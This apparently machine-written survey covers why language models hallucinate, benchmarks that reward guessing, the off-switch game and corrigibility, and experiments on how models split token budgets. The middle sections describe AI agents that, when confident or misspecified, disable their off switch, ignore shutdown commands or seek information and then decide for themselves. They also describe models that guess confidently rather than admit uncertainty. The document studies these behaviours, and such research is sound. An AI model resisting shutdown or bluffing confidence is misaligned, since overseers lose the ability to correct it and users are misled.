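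### Why a good predictor still produces falsehoods

Language models sometimes produce plausible, confident-sounding false statements, an error that researchers call hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that for some kinds of fact, predicting text well leads to hallucination, even if the training text contains no errors.

Their setting is deliberately favorable to the model. Each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact, such as what someone ate for lunch, where, and on which day. All the facts are true. No rule connects one fact to another, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't read.

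Kalai and Vempala used an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, to predict how often new text will contain a fact the model hasn't read. The estimate is the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other training document. If one training document is set aside at random, this share is the chance that its fact is missing from the rest. So if the share is 20%, the next new document has roughly a 20% chance of containing a fact the model has never seen.

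A calibrated predictor of text must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for unseen facts. (Calibration has a special sense here: claims that the model generates with a given probability must turn up in real text about that often, on average.) The model can't tell the unseen truths from the far more numerous unseen falsehoods, so it spreads the 20% over both. When someone uses the model to generate text, about a fifth of its claims of this kind will be false. The exact bound is

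hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents. It holds with at least 99% probability, provided that unseen claims are on average equally likely to be true. With a million documents, a million possible falsehoods for each fact and perfect calibration, a 20% share of facts seen once implies a hallucination rate of at least 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%.

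A calibrated model can still make errors. A model that has never read a stranger's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. These errors arise only because the model has to turn a sound forecast into an assertion.

A model can avoid the bound by predicting text less well. A model that only repeated one true sentence from its training data would never make a false statement, but it would be badly miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. They caution that their result does not prove hallucination is inevitable, and they note that post-training reduces hallucination but also makes models somewhat less calibrated. The result also allows a model to avoid falsehoods while stating its confidence honestly. When asked for the birthday, it can reply "I don't know" and still put the chance of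 any given date at 1/365.

The bound has little bearing on facts that appear many times. Titles of research articles appear on websites, in reference lists and in indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them, yet invented references have been a notorious problem. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. If so, letting the model consult a database would help, even if the database contained only facts from the model's own training data.

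### Errors as failures of a yes-or-no test

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". They compared generating a statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the items on their test are valid statements drawn in proportion to their frequency in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take the test if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

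error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' total probability in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often each error occurs in the two tasks. A false statement that passes as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. True statements that fail the test imply generated errors less directly. If they make up a sizable part of real text, a calibrated model has to give the same total probability to statements below the threshold. Most of that probability will go to false statements, because the true ones are few compared with the possible errors and the model gives each of them very little probability.

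Each birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model that misjudges 10% of the test items must give wrong answers at a rate of at least 0.2 − 2/364 − δ, or about 19% minus δ. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, which training favors.

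If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, apart from correction terms. The term that depends on the number of training examples lowers this minimum by about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also constructed a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the share of facts seen once, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum from calibration alone.

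A model can fail the yes-or-no test for reasons other than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered either 2 or 3. The model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters, so it counts letters poorly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and found the single D, so in this case more computation helped. But no feasible amount of computation will decipher a securely encrypted message without the key, so "I don't know" is the right reply when a model is asked to do that.

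A version published the following year, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely agree with the predicted relationship between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination. The theorem assumes that the answers to different questions are independent and random. This assumption fits strangers' birthdays better than history or medicine, where one fact often makes another more likely.

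### Benchmarks that pay for guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on questions like these, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage abstaining. They examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

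The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but ranks models mainly by accuracy.

Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when its confidence is low and the other always guesses. The one that guesses will score higher on nearly all of these benchmarks, because some of its guesses will be right. Kalai and colleagues report a similar result in the 2026 paper for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

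Kalai and colleagues propose that a benchmark should state its confidence threshold, t, in the question. A typical instruction would ask for an answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, with a penalty of 3 for a mistake and 0 points for "I don't know". (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Several human examinations have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. When the threshold is stated, the best policy is always to answer if the probability of being right exceeds t and otherwise abstain. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. An examiner can check it by varying t and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence.

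OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that the main benchmarks need to change even though special tests for hallucination already exist, because models will keep learning to guess as long as they reward lucky guesses. Web search reduces errors, but models still need to abstain because some questions have no available answer. A benchmark without penalties for wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search fails.

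In practice, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. The right threshold depends on the harm an error would do, and a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that stating a threshold at least makes the grading fair, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, whereas an unstated one leaves the model to guess what the examiner wants. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and silent are crude categories. A person who doesn't know a date may still say "sometime in autumn", which is useful and unlikely to be wrong.

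Kalavasis and colleagues, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan, show that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a calculator and a fixed database could answer the questions these cover, output "I don't know" for everything else and never hallucinate. Such a program is a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, but it would be much less useful than a language model.

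The weakest part of Kalai and colleagues' argument is the claim that benchmark scores are a major reason why current models guess. It follows from arithmetic that guessing raises a score when errors are not penalized, but whether this is a major reason for the models' behavior depends on how strongly developers select for those scores, compared with everything else that shapes post-training. They make a plausible case for the claim, but they do not train otherwise identical models under two grading schemes and compare the results.

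### Handing the decision to a person

Besides acting or doing nothing, an agent can ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice in a game between a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human and is considering an action worth U to them, but it is unsure what U is. It can act at once, bypassing the human's control, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

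If the human always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting. The human allows a good action and stops a bad one, which also serves the robot's objective. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The same reasoning underlies the value of computation, with the result of further thought in place of the human's decision.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot first asks a person who judges wrongly 5% of the time, a good action goes ahead with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.05. The average is then 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5.

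If the robot instead gives probability 0.99 to +10, it expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from asking, so it acts. Because the true probability is still 0.6, this overconfidence leaves the person with 2 on average, 3.5 less than if the robot had asked.

In general, if the robot assigns probability p to +10 and the person errs with probability e, the robot expects 10(2p − 1) from acting and 10(p − e) from asking. Asking is better than acting when p is below 1 − e, and better than switching off when p is above e. The rule for asking has a threshold, like the rule for answering, but this one depends on how reliable the person is. The table applies this rule to a person who errs 5% of the time.

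| Robot's probability for +10 | Expected from acting | Expected from asking | Choice | True average if the probability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −9.4 | −0.2 | switches off | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | asks | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | asks | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | acts | 2 |

A robot that assigns a probability of 0.9 is badly overconfident, but the error does no harm because the robot still asks. The error matters only when it moves the robot's estimate past a threshold that changes what the robot does.

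The value of asking depends on the person's reliability as well as the robot's doubt. If the person gives the wrong verdict half the time, asking yields 10(0.6 − 0.5) = 1, which is less than the 2 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. Waiting is also never better than the best other option if something like lightning stops the robot regardless of the action's value, because the interruption then carries no information about U.

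They also worked out a case in which U can take any value. The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the human makes more mistakes when little is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, which rises with U if the human is at all sensible, and π′ is the rate at which it rises. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. If the robot is certain what U is, the variance is zero and so is the first term, so the robot is willing to wait only if the human never errs.

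Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that receives a noisy observation of what a customer wants, and let the designer make the robot more doubtful by exaggerating the noise. More exaggeration made the robot more willing to wait, but less useful. The average value to the customer was highest when the robot was calibrated, meaning that its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Excess doubt reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it often put the wrong one forward for approval.

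*The Off-Switch Game* treats the human's verdict as the robot's main evidence about what the human wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the human's utilities from that message. The robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is bounded, it leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those utilities. This is a disadvantage of learned models that produce a single best estimate with no measure of doubt.

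### When the agent has no doubt left

These results depend on the robot having the right kind of doubt. Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that programmers may fail to give it that doubt. The off-switch game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general theory of agents that learn a person's goals by interacting with that person. Carey constructed scenarios in which an error in how the agent represents the possible goals removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

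In the earlier example, when a person says stop, a robot that began at 0.6 lowers its probability of +10 to about 0.07. A robot that began at 0.99 lowers it only to about 0.84, because it concludes that the person, who errs 5% of the time, is probably mistaken. It still expects 6.8 from going ahead. If the programmers gave the robot a prior that rules out −10, no number of objections will change its estimate, since evidence can't raise a probability of zero.

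The off switch is supposed to protect people from a robot with badly specified goals, but here the bad specification also removes the robot's incentive to obey the switch. Carey concluded that obedience to shutdown commands should rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers can verify, rather than the correctness of the whole prior and reward function.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is desirable or a flaw that such agents defer only because they are uncertain. Milli and colleagues took the more favorable view, which is reasonable if the agent's confidence is accurate. On average, a robot that is right 99% of the time gets 9.8 by acting and 9.4 by asking, so a person who insists on being asked loses 0.4.

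A second difficulty arises even if the prior was reasonable at the start. As an agent learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less incentive to ask, until it has nothing more to gain from asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that a robot able to learn about the objective from other sources may have an incentive to disable the off switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. People lose control over a confident agent even when its confidence is justified and it mostly acts well. An agent that learned from a faulty model of human behavior may be just as confident but much less accurate, and a person's objections will have little effect on it.

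A robot that knows a person's goals exactly may still have reason to ask them before acting because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the person may know something about the world that the robot doesn't, such as a danger ahead. But the robot can take this into account only if it allows for its own ignorance, so it still needs accurate doubt about what it knows of the world.

Other researchers have tried to make agents corrigible, meaning that the agents do not resist when people correct them or shut them down, without relying on uncertainty about rewards. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends experiments with such alternatives, partly because too much uncertainty about rewards makes a system underperform. One older approach alters the reward so that the agent is indifferent to whether someone switches it off.

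*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximizing a single reward can't meet every standard requirement of corrigibility in all environments of a certain kind. In these environments, an agent that switches off gets no further reward, while one available action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. The paper proposes giving the agent several objectives in a strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. No amount of confidence about the task can then outweigh the off-switch rule, but the designers must specify the safety objectives correctly.

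### From incentives to trained systems

The theorems in this field show which choice has the highest expected payoff under given rules and beliefs, but they can't show that a trained system will make that choice. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about his work with Kalai, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". The off-switch game assumes a robot that has probabilities for what people want, treats commands as evidence and calculates the result. A trained model may instead obey a request to stop because its training rewarded obedience, and it may then fail to obey in circumstances unlike its training.

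The rule for abstaining is easier to compare with models' behavior. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The table gives average scores per question without and with this check. Accuracy counts only right answers, while the other scores subtract 1 for each wrong answer.

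| Model | Accuracy | Score with penalty 1, model not told of it | Score with penalty 1, model told of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, but one who deducted a point for each wrong answer would adopt it. Both decisions would be the same for the other models.

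When the question included a scoring rule that gave no reward for abstaining, the method improved accuracy slightly for all four models. However, Kalai and colleagues had changed the method for that condition, so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The improvement therefore doesn't show that abstaining helps when wrong guesses aren't penalized.

Telling the models about the penalty improved their scores even without the check, most of all for Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not by enough. With scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had abstained from every question.

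Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. A model could also get such a score if it estimated its chances of being right fairly well but failed to apply the threshold. The score can't distinguish these explanations, because it depends only on whether the model answered and whether it was right. A researcher would have to separately measure the model's confidence on each question and check whether the model answered when that confidence was below the stated threshold.

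## Experiments on how language models spend limited computation

Language models can change how they work on a problem as it gets larger. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave four models 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle shows a series of trials, with the values (0 or 1) of 3 to 16 variables and the outcome of each trial. Exactly two of the variables determine the outcome, through a rule that the model is given. Under the rule AND, the outcome is 1 only if both variables are 1. Under XOR, it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model has to find the right pair among 3 to 120 candidates, depending on the number of variables.

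One method is to test pairs one at a time, checking each against the trials and moving on to the next if it fails. The other is elimination, which goes through the trials in order and strikes out every pair that a trial contradicts. Elimination needs a record of all the surviving pairs, but it may finish sooner. With three variables, the models mostly tested pairs, and as the number of variables grew they moved towards elimination. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next-Thinking, showed this shift, as did their counterparts without a separate reasoning stage. On XOR and its opposite, XNOR, the DeepSeek models moved only part of the way towards elimination, and the Qwen models hardly used it at all.

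DeepSeek-R1 also wrote more as the number of variables and trials increased, and it wrote even more for XOR and XNOR. Its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without a reasoning stage, got worse at XOR and XNOR as the puzzles grew. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer without writing out any steps, it failed on all but the smallest puzzles.

### Did the models weigh costs?

Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for saving computation. But their experiment did not give the models a fixed budget to allocate or penalize length. Since they did not test different penalties per token, their conclusion is open to the objection that any choice can look optimal if one assumes a suitable penalty for computation.

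Hu and colleagues argue that elimination is less useful under XOR because a single trial rules out few pairs, which is true of the most informative trials but not of the average trial. With four variables and an AND rule, a trial where only A and B are 1 and the outcome is 1 settles the puzzle, and no single XOR trial can do that. But if 0 and 1 are equally likely and the variables are independent, an AND trial eliminates about 1.4 of the five wrong pairs on average, while an XOR trial eliminates 2.5. AND does make the bookkeeping easier, since a positive trial lets the solver cross out whole variables instead of individual pairs. The models' limited use of elimination for XOR may still be a sensible response to the harder bookkeeping, but confirming this would require measuring how much harder it is.

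The measurements are also noisy. Another language model, Kimi-K2, classified the methods from the written reasoning, and it matched human labels on 86% of 100 test responses. When Hu and colleagues tried to predict the method from the number of pairs and the number of trials, their best regression had a pseudo R² of 0.16, where 0 means that the predictors don't help. The number of pairs alone gave 0.147, while their measure of complexity, the ratio of available information to possible pairs, gave only 0.032. So larger puzzles do make the models use elimination more often, but most of the variation has some other source.

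Hu and colleagues mention a rival explanation for the long answers. A model may write more on a hard puzzle because its attention mechanism can't otherwise keep track of intermediate results. The length would then reflect a limitation rather than a decision about how much effort the puzzle needs.

### Exams with one budget for all questions

When several questions share a token budget, tokens spent on one are unavailable for the others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a 10-point question, and another 1,000 tokens would raise it to 60%, an expected gain of 1 point. If the same tokens would give it a 40% chance on a 5-point question it hasn't started, they would gain 2 points there, and the model should leave the first question unfinished. The value of computation on one question is thus its expected gain minus what the same tokens would gain on another.

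In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built exams of 5, 10 and 20 mathematics questions to see whether reasoning models make such choices. They showed each model all the questions, their point values and a total token budget, and instructed it to maximize its score. The model could work in any order, skip questions and come back to them. After the reasoning ended, they collected the answers with a follow-up request that did not count against the budget. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two larger ones, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They used the question labels in the reasoning text to estimate how many tokens each model spent on each question.

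They then computed rank correlations between the model's effort on a question and the question's position, difficulty and point value. They held difficulty constant when measuring the correlation with position, and position constant when measuring the correlation with difficulty.

| Questions in the exam | Effort and position | Effort and difficulty | Effort and point value | Order of work and position |
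|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The models mostly worked on the questions in order and put less effort into later ones. The correlation between a question's position and the effort spent on it averaged −0.34. In the 20-question exams, the open models did substantial work on an average of only 40% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash did so on 23%.

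Some of this is consistent with using the budget well. A limited budget covers a smaller share of a longer exam however well the model uses it. If all questions carry the same points and nobody can tell which are easy, the printed order is as good as any other. Ignoring the point values is harder to justify. In the exams used for that comparison, Fan and colleagues had assigned each question between 1 and 15 points at random, regardless of difficulty. A model with time for 8 of 20 such questions could pick the most valuable ones, worth about 12 points each on average, while the first 8 on the page would average 8 points. The values are in the prompt, so the model could do this without any insight into its own abilities.

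This is also the most direct evidence here on whether models try harder when the stakes are higher. In the 5-question exams, where time was least scarce, the correlation between points and effort was zero. In the longest exams, the correlation was 0.11, far weaker than the effect of position.

Choosing the questions that yield the most points per token requires more self-knowledge. To identify these questions for each model, Fan and colleagues let it attempt every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They divided each question's points by the tokens used, and assigned a value of zero if the model got it wrong. In exams of 10 questions with random point values, printed from easiest to hardest, the questions a model worked on had a 59% overlap with an equal number of its best-value questions, exactly the overlap expected by chance. They had a 76% overlap with the same number of questions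 from the start of the exam. Models spent about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the larger budget.

Fan and colleagues also arranged exams in which the easiest questions carried the most points. When these questions came first, answering in order was a good strategy. When the hardest and least valuable questions came first, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro still worked mostly in order, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points. Most of the smaller models lost little or nothing. Some of them departed from the printed order. The 7-billion-parameter model kept to it and also lost nothing, but its scores were low regardless of the order.

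When told to plan their token use, the models spread their tokens more widely but did not get better at choosing where to use them. In the 20-question exams, the open models worked on 54% of the questions instead of 40%. But the link between the printed order of the questions and the order in which the models worked on them barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.60, and the models still did not put more effort into questions worth more points.

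As a simple baseline, Fan and colleagues ran each question separately with an equal share of the budget. In 5-question exams, the models did better than this baseline when they managed the budget themselves, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. In 20-question exams, all seven models did worse, by an average of 5.0 points. Part of this loss may come from the distraction of having many questions in one prompt, which running them separately also removed.

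### Contests measured against solo performance

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, asked how many problems a model could have solved if its budget had been divided better. They drew 300 problems each from olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. They ranked the problems by how much three models wrote without a limit, and labelled the half with the shortest responses easy, the next third medium and the rest hard. Each subject has 50 contests, and each contest contains three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order and without the labels.

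In one version of the contests, models work only in text and have a limit on tokens. In the other, they can run code and use other tools, and the limit is on those actions. Wang and colleagues first measured how many tokens or actions each model used on a contest with no limit, then allowed it 20% or 80% of that number.

To build the reference, they ran each problem alone under five caps (5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the unlimited contest amount), with five attempts at each. A program then checked all 46,656 ways to give each of the six problems one of these caps or nothing. It chose the combination within the budget that had the highest expected number of correct answers, based on the solo success rates. Across six models, two versions, three subjects and two budgets, this reference beat the model's own contest score in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. The table gives the results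 for mathematics without tools.

| Model | Contest score, 20% budget | Reference, 20% budget | Contest score, 80% budget | Reference, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.34 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 5.08 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.54 | 3.70 | 4.32 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.32 | 3.08 | 2.72 | 3.72 |
| Hy-3 | 2.40 | 3.36 | 3.72 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2.52 | 2.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 4.96 |

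No model could follow the reference policy during a contest, because the program makes its choices after the solo attempts, using their results. Chance also inflates the reference's score. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time whatever the cap. With five attempts at each of five caps, the success rates will vary by chance, and the highest will average about 75%. If all the caps fit the budget, the program uses 75% as the model's success rate instead of the true 50%. A tight budget limits which caps the program can choose, but the bias always favors the reference. This makes the reference's near-perfect record against the models less impressive, and the size of the gap matters more. The gap averaged 1.16 problems out of six in the version without tools.

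The published description also doesn't quite match the reported scores. If the smallest cap is 5%, a 20% budget can cover at most four problems, so the reference score can't exceed 4. Yet three of the 18 reference scores without tools at that budget are above 4, including the 4.30 for Claude Opus 4.8 in the table.

Some of the budgets hardly test how models allocate computation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with reasoning switched off, so they wrote little even without a limit, and a budget of one fifth of that was very small. GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens to answer six abstract reasoning problems. In the experiments with tools, thinking in text did not count toward the budget. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was allowed only 2 actions that did count for six mathematics problems, and it still solved 4.48 of them on average.

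Wang and colleagues also estimated what an equal split would achieve. They counted a problem as solved if any of 25 solo attempts solved it using no more than a sixth of the contest budget. At the 80% budget without tools, the estimated equal split beat the models' own allocation for three of the six models according to the paper's summary, and for four according to its detailed results. Because one such success in 25 attempts was enough, this estimate is more generous than the equal split that Fan and colleagues ran.

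The effect of a problem's position doesn't depend on either estimate. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, even though the problems were in random order. At the 20% budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of a model's output (an equal share would be 16.7%). When Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points, so having six problems in the prompt was probably not the main cause.

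Ten annotators read the contest records to find out why models missed problems that the reference would have spent compute on. At the 20% budget, four of the six models missed these problems most often because they had spent the budget on other problems, which explained between 42% of the misses for GLM-5.2 and 95% for Hy-3. Qwen3.7-Max more often reached the problem too late. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses had more varied causes, most often a failure to submit a complete answer in the right format. At 80%, four models most often stopped after partial progress, which explained 67% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses. For GLM-5.2, Hy-3 and GPT-5.5, the main cause changed from spending the budget on other problems to giving up too early on problems they could solve. Only one annotator read each record, so the level of agreement between annotators is unknown.

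### Plans made in advance

A model that works straight through a list may never stop to plan. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) ruled this out by asking models only for a plan. Each model received about 30 problems and a token budget, and had to list which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to set aside for each. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and Humanity's Last Exam. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta had already run each model once on each problem, so they knew whether it had succeeded and how many tokens it had used. In the main tests, the budget was half the total number of tokens the model had used on the problems in the set.

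They scored every plan in two ways. With advisory allocations, each problem costs what it cost in the earlier run, and the scoring stops at the first problem that no longer fits the budget. With binding allocations, the model pays exactly what it set aside, and a problem counts only if that amount covers the earlier cost. The efficiency of a plan is

(plan's score − average score of a random order) / (best possible score − average score of a random order).

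A random order therefore gets 0 and a perfect plan gets 1.

Suppose a model has a budget of 8,000 tokens and can solve four problems, which need 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens. It orders them from fewest tokens needed to most and allocates 2,000 to each. If the allocations are advisory, it solves the first two problems, which is the best possible result, so its efficiency is 1. If they are binding, it solves only the first. Attempting the problems in random order solves 1.67 on average, so the efficiency is (1 − 1.67) / (2 − 1.67) = −2. The model could have solved two problems under the binding rule by allocating 4,000 tokens to each of the first two and none to the others.

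Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. The average efficiency was 0.10 with advisory allocations, barely better than a random order, and −0.60 with binding ones. As the example shows, one mistake can produce a large negative efficiency when the random and perfect scores are close. The random order also involves no forecasts of how much computation a problem will take, even when the models have to make them. So −0.60 does not mean that the models would have done better by setting aside random amounts.

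In a further analysis that shows more clearly where the plans went wrong, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta took one set of plans and changed only how many tokens each problem got. They kept the chosen problems, their order and the total budget the same.

| Tokens for each chosen problem | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| The model's own allocation, binding | −0.57 |
| Equal shares of the budget, binding | −0.13 |
| Cost in the earlier run plus 20%, binding | 0.12 |
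| The model's own allocation, advisory | 0.21 |

The models had set aside too little computation for 80% of the problems they chose, typically about a quarter of what the problem had used. Giving each problem an equal share, which requires no forecast, closed more than half the gap between binding and advisory scores. Ten configurations made the same error when Al Nazi and Roy Dipta gave each one only problems it had solved before, so choosing hopeless problems could not explain it. The models did predict relative computation somewhat better than chance. In those sets, they put the problem that needed less computation first in 61.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random order.

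Extended reasoning generally made the models better at solving problems but did not consistently improve their plans. It did help them spot questions that have no answer. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed such questions into the sets, ten models left out an average of 26% of them without extended reasoning and 47% with it.

The scores assume that a problem takes the same amount of computation on every run, but a model may work differently when given a limit. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested this by telling three models to solve each problem within the amount they had set aside. GLM 5.1 stayed within it on 16% of the problems and Kimi K2.5 on 6%. All three models were still more accurate than in the original runs, with GLM 5.1 rising from 8.8% to 17.1%. An allocation that looks too small therefore does not always lead to a wrong answer, but the model may exceed it unless something outside the model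 enforces it.

### Why effort adapts within a problem but not between problems

The logic puzzles and the exams seem to support opposite conclusions because they test different abilities. Within a single problem, the model can judge from its work so far whether to continue. If six pairs remain after five trials, for example, it can see that it hasn't finished. It doesn't need to make a forecast or weigh tokens spent on this problem against tokens spent on another. This account fits the exam results, in which harder questions got more tokens but the effect shrank from 0.33 to 0.11 as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues infer from this that models react to difficulty once they are working on a question, because a model that had planned to save tokens for hard questions would also do so under pressure.

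To divide a fixed amount of computation between problems, a model has to estimate how much computation the problems it hasn't started will take and how likely it is to solve them, then compare those estimates with the ones for the problem it is working on. The plans in *TRIAGE* show that models are poor at estimating the computation. Separate experiments test whether they can predict their own success.

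Bad forecasts can't be the whole explanation, because models also ignored point values that they only had to read. Information during the work didn't reliably help either. In the contests with tools, all six models could see results and their remaining budget, but only four ever made a substantial change of strategy in response to new evidence, in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. Training may be part of the reason. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned to reason from rewards for correct final answers, and a model rewarded this way one problem at a time never has to sacrifice one problem for another.

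Wang and colleagues argue that the ability to allocate a budget is distinct from general ability, because a combined score on more than fifty benchmarks did not predict the gap between contest and reference. More capable models tended to have slightly smaller gaps (average correlation −0.29), but the comparison included only five models, too few to establish a relationship or rule one out. None of these experiments tested the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google with their reasoning switched on, so the results may not apply to them.

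Another open question is whether the models' poor choices come from limited computation or from imitating the people who wrote their training text. Hu and colleagues cite research in which people preferred rules like AND to rules like XOR, so a model could have learned the same preference from that text. But DeepSeek-V3 did much better on the puzzles when it could write out its steps. Its training was the same in both cases, which suggests that limited computation lowered its accuracy. This doesn't explain why the Qwen models avoided elimination for XOR even when they had room to reason.

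People also often work through exams from top to bottom. If exam-like wording triggered a habit copied from people, different wording should change the plans. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta described the same task to two models as a neutral planning problem, as a job for an autonomous agent and as a timed exam. The efficiencies changed somewhat, but binding allocations lowered them under every description. This is weak evidence against the word "exam" being the cause, though the models may have learned the habit so thoroughly that it no longer depends on the wording.

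### Scheduling from outside and training from within

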